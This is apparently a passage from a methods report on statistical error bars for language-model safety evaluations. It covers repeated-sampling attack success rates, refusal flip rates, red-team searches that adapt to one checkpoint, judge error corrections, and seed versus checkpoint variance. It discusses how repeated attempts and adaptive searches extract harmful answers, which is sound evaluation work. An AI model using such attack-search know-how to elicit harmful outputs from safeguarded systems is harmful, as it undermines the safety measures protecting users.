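Repeated sampling at temperature 1.0 eventually produces harmful answers to many more requests than a single attempt does, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports. Some red-team tests therefore count a prompt as a success if any of k attempts works. For a prompt whose attempts succeed independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

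1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this differs from the chance of success on a single attempt. They criticise a published comparison that gave one attack method 392 attempts per prompt and the other one attempt. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

The metric also transforms the spread. By the delta method, a small standard deviation in p is multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). Here is the effect for 50 attempts when p has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points across checkpoints:

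| Chance per attempt | Chance of a success in 50 attempts | Standard deviation of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22.2% | 7.8 points |
| 2% | 63.6% | 3.7 points |
| 10% | 99.5% | 0.06 points |

The same uncertainty in p has almost no effect on the estimated success rate over repeated attempts for the most vulnerable prompt, but a very large effect for the least vulnerable one. Multiplying a single-attempt error bar by a constant therefore can't give the right error bar for both.

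Even an accurate single-attempt failure rate doesn't determine the failure rate over repeated attempts, which also depends on how failures are distributed over prompts. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at every prompt, and another always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others. Both have a single-attempt rate of 1%, but with 50 independent attempts per prompt, the first would on average fail at least once on 39.5% of prompts and the second on 1%. If two seeds produced these models, their single-attempt rates would show no spread despite this difference.

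Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in an experiment with 100 prompts and 49 attempts at each. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% for most decoding settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success rose with temperature because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A tester who reports this share therefore has to calculate it separately for each checkpoint or run before measuring its spread.

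The number of queries matters in a similar way after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest probability of a given harmful behaviour across a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. They used this to forecast risks for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. A maximum over 500 prompts therefore can't be used as an estimate of the maximum over millions of users' requests, even if every checkpoint gives the same value.

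### Sampling seeds and training seeds

A December 2025 study, *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a fixed model changes its answer. It tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful requests, generating five responses to each request at each temperature. Its seeds control only decoding, so the results don't measure variation across training seeds.

A second language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The study's flip rate is the share of prompts whose five responses don't all receive the same label. It averaged 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

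GPU rounding can change a model's response even at temperature 0. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of prompts. The judge also gave different labels to identical Qwen responses on nine prompts, which account for at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0.

A flip rate is itself an any-of-k metric, so it rises with the number of responses. A prompt that the model fulfils 10% of the time has a 41% chance of producing both outcomes in five responses. The rate also depends on how responses are labelled. Over all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, 24.9% of prompts flipped with three labels, compared with 11.4% when partial compliance counted as refusal.

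Using 19.4% as an error bar on the harmfulness rate would be a serious mistake, because decoding noise makes individual decisions unreliable but mostly averages out in the total. If all the decoding noise at temperature 1.0 came from the 170 prompts that make up this share, and each was as uncertain as a coin toss, the standard deviation of the rate over 876 prompts would be √170/(2 × 876), or 0.7 percentage points.

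### Searches that adapt to one model

Automated and human red teams often keep changing their prompts until one succeeds. If they do this against the final checkpoint and then reuse the successful prompts on earlier checkpoints, the attack success rate will probably be lower on the earlier ones. This can happen even if the earlier checkpoints are just as vulnerable, because the red teams chose prompts that work on the final one.

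The threshold model illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the search finds prompts that are 0.1 beyond the final checkpoint's threshold, and the tendency to refuse differs between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.2. The success rate is 100% on the final checkpoint, by construction, and Φ(0.1/0.2), or 69%, on any other. If checkpoints closer to the end of training have weights more similar to the final checkpoint's, the success rate will rise towards the end, and the model will appear to be getting less safe.

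Peng and colleagues found that attack prompts can be fragile, though their sample was tiny. A public collection contained only six prompts that had succeeded against LLaMA2-7B-chat, and four of these worked in their test on the unchanged model. Small random changes to the weights produced models on which the prompts succeeded much less often. Prompts may transfer even less well between seeds, since Chang and colleagues found that the most successful attack template usually changed from one pretraining run to another.

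Running a new search against every checkpoint avoids this selection effect, but it measures how vulnerable each model is to an attacker who adapts to it. It also adds the randomness of the search. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the outcomes of three repeats of one search on an unchanged model had an average correlation of only 0.62. To separate this randomness from differences between models, a tester has to repeat the search on one model. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across training runs and 3 points across repeated searches on one model, differences between models account for a standard deviation of √(16 − 9), or about 2.6 points.

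A developer deciding whether to release a model should search for attacks on the version that users will get. Supporting a claim about the training recipe requires a new search for each training run, because attackers will adapt to whichever model the recipe produces.

A search that finds nothing is evidence of safety only if the search succeeds more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Kaur treats a search's success rate as depending on both the model and the search procedure. If a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed search shifts the odds by a factor of 9 towards safety, but the odds wouldn't change if it succeeded against 90% of both. Failed searches against 20 checkpoints of one run can't count as 20 independent failures, for the same reason that the 10,000 clean answers couldn't count as independent trials. *Estimating Rare Events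 in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that a successful search doesn't show how often the model fails in use.

### Judge error

All these scores also depend on the judge that labels the answers. Let α be the true harmfulness rate, q₁ the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it labels harmful) and q₀ its specificity (the share of harmless answers it labels harmless). The expected score is

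q₁α + (1 − q₀)(1 − α)

With a true rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the expected score is 2.9%, and about two thirds of the answers that count as harmful are harmless. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this bias with an older formula from medical testing. If s is the observed score, the corrected rate is

(s + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

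The developer has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from answers that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. If 500 test answers give a score of 2.9%, and the two estimates come from 200 harmless and 200 harmful answers, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a corrected rate of 1.0% with a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 0.7 points for the uncorrected score. Almost two thirds of the variance comes from estimating the specificity. More test prompts, checkpoints or seeds would not remove that part, because every score relies on the same estimate.

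A judge that misses harmful answers also makes the upper limit from the rule of three too low. Kaya's judge labelled 21.1% of one model's answers harmful, whereas human labels gave 38.3%. These rates, and how often humans agreed with the judge's harmful labels, imply that its sensitivity was about one half. If such a judge found no harm in 500 answers, the upper limit would be about 1.2% instead of 0.6%, even ignoring uncertainty about the sensitivity.

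Judge error can also change between checkpoints. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes in the style of a model's output alone could raise a safety judge's false-negative rate by up to 0.24. If half of a model's answers are harmful, a change of that size would lower its measured harm rate by 12 percentage points without any change in safety. Fine-tuning often changes style, so some of the measured spread across checkpoints or seeds may come from the judge.

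False positives inflate attack success rates most when a test counts any success among many attempts. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, then 39.5% of prompts will show at least one false success in 50 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited judges against human labels and found that attacks that make many attempts benefited disproportionately from false positives. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance on adversarial tests. When a judge is that poor, the correction of Lee and colleagues divides by a number close to zero, so the corrected rate has a very large standard error no matter how many models the developer trains.

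## Building an interval from one run or a few

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and attacks it with 500 independent red-team prompts, with one answer per prompt at temperature zero. The final checkpoint has an attack success rate of 12%, and its standard deviation over the last 20 checkpoints is 1.2 points. The developer can stop there, continue training several times from a saved checkpoint, or train again from the start with new seeds.

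### One run

For the released model, the item-sampling interval is enough. With 60 successes in 500 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 9.4% to 15.1%. (A rate near zero needs an upper limit instead.)

When reporting on the recipe, the developer can add the checkpoint spread, but only as a description of this run. The final score plus or minus 1.96 checkpoint standard deviations is 12 ± 2.4, and including item-sampling error widens it to about 12 ± 3.7. Neither interval includes the run effect R, so the developer should label either one "one training run; excludes variation between runs". Without that label, readers may treat small differences between recipes as real. Kirouane and Petrocheilos made such comparisons themselves, then varied the seed and found that some of the differences were too small to interpret.

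Before reporting the 1.2 points, the developer should check four things, starting with the learning-rate schedule. The checkpoint spread shrinks with the learning rate, so a window in which the rate falls to zero mixes checkpoints from very different distributions. The schedule can also change the seed spread. *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained models with 111 million weights five times at each setting and found little variation in loss between runs, except with a constant schedule at the highest learning rate, where some runs did not fully recover from loss spikes.

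The developer next checks for a trend by fitting a straight line to the 20 scores and measuring the spread around it. If that spread is 0.6 points, the trend accounts for three quarters of the variance. Half the mean squared difference between neighbouring scores gives a second estimate of the variance. A steady rise of 4 points over the window adds about 1.6 to the ordinary variance but only 0.02 to this estimate.

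Correlation between checkpoints is harder to detect, because it also lowers the estimate from neighbouring scores. If the correlation falls geometrically with distance, the variance of 20 checkpoints is on average about 10% too low when neighbours have a correlation of 0.5, and about 53% too low when they have a correlation of 0.9. Heineman and colleagues assume independent checkpoints and calculate that nine are enough for the estimated standard deviation to be within one true standard deviation of the truth. This criterion is too lenient for an error bar, because any estimate below twice the true value meets it, however small. By their own formula, two checkpoints are already enough.

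Finally, the developer recalculates the spread over the last 10, 20 and 30 checkpoints, and again with each checkpoint left out in turn. The run is still drifting if the spread keeps growing as more checkpoints are included. If removing one checkpoint makes the spread collapse, the spread reflects that checkpoint rather than the run as a whole.

If a check fails, publishing the curve of scores is better than summarising it in one number. Passing all four checks shows only that the developer has measured the checkpoint spread well. The seed spread could still be several times larger.

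### Several continuations of one run

A developer who has saved a checkpoint with its optimiser state can continue training from it several times, with a new data order each time. Every branch completes the learning-rate schedule, so its final model is comparable to the released one. This avoids the problems of trend and changing learning rates. It also takes little compute. If the branches split after a fraction b of training, k branches use the compute of b + k(1 − b) full runs in total. Three branches from the 90% point therefore use the compute of 1.2 runs.

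*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used this design for a model with 1.6 billion weights. It continued training from the 90% checkpoint on three separate sets of text, so the spread in scores reflects both the choice of text and its order. The average scores over ten benchmarks were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the scores ranged from 63.1 to 64.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The paper concludes that the average is a stable measure, but the three branches shared the first 90% of their training.

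In the law of total variance, with the weights at the branch point as Z, branches from one checkpoint estimate only the first term, the variance that remains once those weights are fixed, and only for that checkpoint. They give no information about the second term, which contains the effects of the initial weights, the earlier data order and the basin reached early in training.

Even the first term can depend heavily on the branch point. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) slightly perturbed checkpoints of a model with 77 million weights, then continued training each original and its perturbed copy on identical batches. After 1,000 steps, the two disagreed on the most probable next token about 27% of the time if they had split at step 2,000, but only 1% to 1.5% if they had split at step 4,000. Across three seeds, the sensitive checkpoints came between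 steps 1,500 and 3,500 and the insensitive ones between steps 4,000 and 5,000. Branching late may therefore make the spread look reassuringly small, so it is worth trying more than one branch point.

These copies differed only by a tiny initial perturbation. Kwok and colleagues argue that such experiments give a lower bound on the instability of ordinary training, where the noise also differs at every later step. Branches used to estimate variation between runs therefore need new data orders.

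The developer should also compare the branches' answers prompt by prompt. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the perturbation changed 28 of 200 answers but left accuracy unchanged at 56.0%. Two branches with the same attack success rate could also be vulnerable to different attacks.

How much of the seed spread a new data order can recover probably depends on the kind of model. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained image generators repeatedly and scored them by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Changing only the data order from the start of training gave 51% of the full seed spread. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the share was 88% for a language model's loss. Branches that split later would normally recover less. HiGrad also splits a run into branches, but the theory behind its intervals doesn't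 cover deep networks.

### Reseeding only the last stage

Safety fine-tuning with several seeds is also a branching design, with the pretrained base as the shared checkpoint. A study of speech models shows that this design can badly underestimate the variation when the training recipe includes pretraining.

Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026), in *GSLM2*, train their system in two stages. An encoder learns to convert speech into a sequence of discrete units, and a language model then learns to predict those units. They trained eight encoders with different seeds, then trained a language model on the output of each, keeping the language model's seed fixed. Next they kept one encoder and trained the language model with eight different seeds. They repeated both experiments with units from eight layers of the encoder and pooled the variances. They also did eight runs with identical seeds to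 measure the remaining variation, which was small.

| Test | Language-model seed only, in points | Encoder seed, in points | Both, in points | Encoder's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real words against invented ones | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 98% |
| Grammatical sentences against ungrammatical ones | 0.38 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 87% |
| True story ending against a random one | 0.60 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 75% |
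| True story ending against a plausible one | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 67% |

Reseeding only the language model would give an error bar 16% as wide as it should be on the word test and 57% as wide on the harder story test. If scores are Gaussian, a nominal 95% interval built this way around one final score would cover the recipe mean 25% of the time on the word test and 74% on the harder story test.

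The estimate of the encoder's share of the variance may be somewhat too high. A new encoder changes the units the language model trains on, so the language model's training can diverge even with a fixed seed. Higuchi and colleagues assume that fixing the seed removes the language model's contribution to the first experiment. If the language model contributed its full variance to that experiment, the encoder's share would be 97% on the word test and 51% on the harder story test. Even then, reseeding only the last stage would miss at least half of the variance.

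The study covers one small system with eight runs per setting, and scores on the harder story test were close to chance. Still, its results agree in direction with Chang and colleagues' findings on safety training. The missing variance matters only for claims about the whole training recipe, which require runs with new seeds from the first stage onward.

### A few full runs

Before running several seeds, the developer should check that the seed controls everything it is meant to. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed setting never reached the component that shuffles the data. All three runs in each group trained on the examples in the same order, so the reported spread reflects initialisation but not data order.

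The developer should also choose the seeds, and the rule for discarding failed runs, before seeing any results. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated grid world, listed all 30 of its seeds in a plan before training began. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, wrote their rule for excluding divergent runs only after one run's validation loss had jumped from 1.46 to 6.99 and they had seen its test scores. Excluding such a run is reasonable if the developer would also discard it in practice, but the interval then describes only runs that pass the rule.

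With m independent runs, a mean score x̄ and a standard deviation s across runs, the 95% interval for the recipe mean is

x̄ ± t × s / √m

where t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. A new run varies around the recipe mean, so the interval that predicts its score is wider:

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/m)

Both formulas assume that scores are Gaussian across runs. The same assumption gives a 95% interval for the true seed spread as a multiple of s:

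| Runs | Half-width for the recipe mean | Half-width for a new run | True seed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 s | 15.6 s | 0.45 s to 32 s |
| 3 | 2.5 s | 5.0 s | 0.52 s to 6.3 s |
| 5 | 1.2 s | 3.0 s | 0.60 s to 2.9 s |
| 10 | 0.7 s | 2.4 s | 0.69 s to 1.83 s |

Suppose the developer now trains the refusal model with two more seeds, and the three final attack success rates are 12%, 15% and 21%. The mean is 16% and the standard deviation is 4.6 points. The interval for the recipe mean is 16 ± 11.4, compared with 12 ± 2.4 from the first run's checkpoints. The checkpoint interval is much narrower, but it excludes both new scores and the three-run mean.

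The interval is wide mostly because there are only three runs. If the developer knew that the true seed spread was 4.6 points, the interval would be 16 ± 5.2, but the data are compatible with a spread anywhere from 2.4 to 28.8 points. Three runs are still enough to show that the models really differ. If they didn't, independent errors on 500 prompts would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, and a spread of 4.6 or more would occur less than once in a thousand trials.

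For a new run, the interval is 16 ± 22.8, which extends below zero. One remedy is to do the calculation on log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the endpoints back to percentages:

| Interval | What it describes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First run, checkpoint spread | This run late in training | 9.6% to 14.4% |
| First run, Wilson | The released model on similar prompts | 9.4% to 15.1% |
| Three runs, t interval | Recipe mean | 4.6% to 27.4% |
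| Three runs, t interval on log-odds | A typical run | 7.4% to 30.0% |
| Three runs, prediction interval | A new run | −6.8% to 38.8% |
| Three runs, prediction interval on log-odds | A new run | 3.4% to 49.7% |

The log-odds intervals can't include impossible rates, and they extend further upwards, which is the direction that matters for safety. But averaging log-odds gives 15.7%, which estimates the median rate across runs rather than the mean. The method also fails if any run scores exactly 0% or 100%.

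Using log-odds doesn't solve the problem of scores that fall into separate groups. Suppose nine runs in ten have a rate near 12% and one in ten has a rate near 40%, so the recipe mean is 14.8%. Three runs from the 12% group with a standard deviation of 1 point would give an interval of 12% ± 2.5 points, which excludes that mean and doesn't reflect the runs near 40%.

Whether scores are close to Gaussian depends on the training recipe. With 19 to 25 networks at each stage of training, Dufour and colleagues found ranges consistent with a Gaussian distribution. When they varied only the data order, most networks had similar scores but a few were much worse. Three runs are too few to tell these cases apart, so developers should publish every run's score alongside the interval.

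The intervals from several runs also describe performance on the same 500 prompts. With K answers per prompt, and independent effects of the kind that *Memory or a Clock?* separates, the variance of the mean score is

σ²_seed/m + σ²_prompt/n + σ²_seed×prompt/(mn) + σ²_noise/(mnK)

The third term covers prompts that are harder for some runs than for others. Adding prompts does not reduce the first term, and adding runs does not reduce the second. In the example, including the full item-sampling error widens the interval for the recipe mean only from ±11.4 to about ±11.8, even though this double-counts some of the noise.

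The choice of interval can change whether a difference between models is significant. Pant and colleagues fine-tuned each model with three seeds and scored the generated text by its overlap with reference answers. Gemma-2-2B scored 1.59 points below Qwen2.5-3B, a difference that was significant when they resampled test items but not when they treated the three runs as the sample.

A consistent effect can still be clear with three seeds. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared models with and without an initial phase of artificial data, using the same three seeds for both. The gains in average score were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, which give a paired interval of about 1.8 ± 0.3. On a grammar test, however, the change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so its direction depended on the seed.

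### Calibrating a ratio on small models

Another approach is to train small models many times, divide their seed spread by their checkpoint spread, and multiply a large model's checkpoint spread by this ratio. If small refusal models gave a ratio of 3, the first run's checkpoint spread of 1.2 points would imply a seed spread of 3.6 points. The interval around that run's score would be 12 ± 7.1, which, unlike the checkpoint interval, contains the mean of the three runs.

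This approach is attractive because it saves computation. Each of the 20 one-billion-weight models that Heineman and colleagues trained took about 1,150 GPU-hours. At the same number of training tokens per weight, training computation grows with the square of model size, so one run with 32 billion weights would take about 1.2 million GPU-hours on similar hardware. The 20 small runs would take 2% of that. Evaluation requires additional computation, and Heineman and colleagues used 94,000 GPU-hours for it across all the models in their study.

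The ratio carries over only if the small and large models share a learning-rate schedule, optimiser and window of checkpoints, and if the same stages get new seeds. The small models must also be scored on the same safety test, because seed spread varies between tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy generally varied a lot between seeds, but it was relatively stable on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations.

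Test noise needs separate treatment because it can change with model size. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that larger models had a lower standard error of the validation loss from a finite test sample, and subtracted this error before estimating the variation from seeds. A developer should also subtract test noise from both spreads before calculating the ratio.

Above all, the ratio between seed spread and checkpoint spread must stay the same as models grow, and there is little evidence that it does. Heineman and colleagues compared OLMo 2 models with 1.5 and 32 billion weights. Relative checkpoint spread fell from 0.250 in the smaller model to 0.040 in the larger one on a maths test, but barely changed on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning (0.014 and 0.013). For the ratio to hold, relative seed spread would also have to fall sixfold on the maths test and stay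 constant on SocialIQA, but Heineman and colleagues did not measure it at these sizes.

Dufour and colleagues measured the spread in scores across seeds for image generators of four sizes. As a share of the mean score, the spread was 0.74%, 1.24%, 1.72% and 1.42% from smallest to largest. It stayed within a fairly narrow band but did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

Small changes to the recipe can matter as much as size. Higuchi and colleagues measured the encoder's seed spread for five versions of their recipe, and on the word test it ranged from 0.99 to 2.53 points. A ratio calibrated on an older recipe could therefore be wrong for a newer one, even at the same size.

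Sampling error adds further uncertainty, even if the true ratio is the same at both sizes. With ten small runs and 20 independent checkpoints from the large run, the predicted seed spread has a 95% margin of about a factor of 1.75 in either direction. In the example, the prediction of 3.6 points has an interval of 2.1 to 6.3 points.

Developers can check whether the ratio changes with model size before paying for any large runs. van der Wal and colleagues released about 7,000 checkpoints from their new pretraining runs, so the ratio could be compared directly across five model sizes. However, a ratio calibrated on the four smaller sizes would not have predicted the two failed runs at the largest size.

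A few large runs can then test the prediction. The three refusal runs had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, against a prediction of 3.6. If the prediction were right, a spread at least this large would occur about 20% of the time, so this is not strong enough evidence to reject it. But three runs are a weak test. If the true seed spread were twice the prediction, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the error 47% of the time with three runs, 67% with five and 90% with ten.

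The large runs can use different recipes. Two runs of each of ten similar recipes give ten degrees of freedom for estimating a common seed spread, compared with nine from ten runs of one recipe. A laboratory that already trains many variants would need only one extra run of each, but the pooled estimate is valid only if the variants have similar seed spreads.
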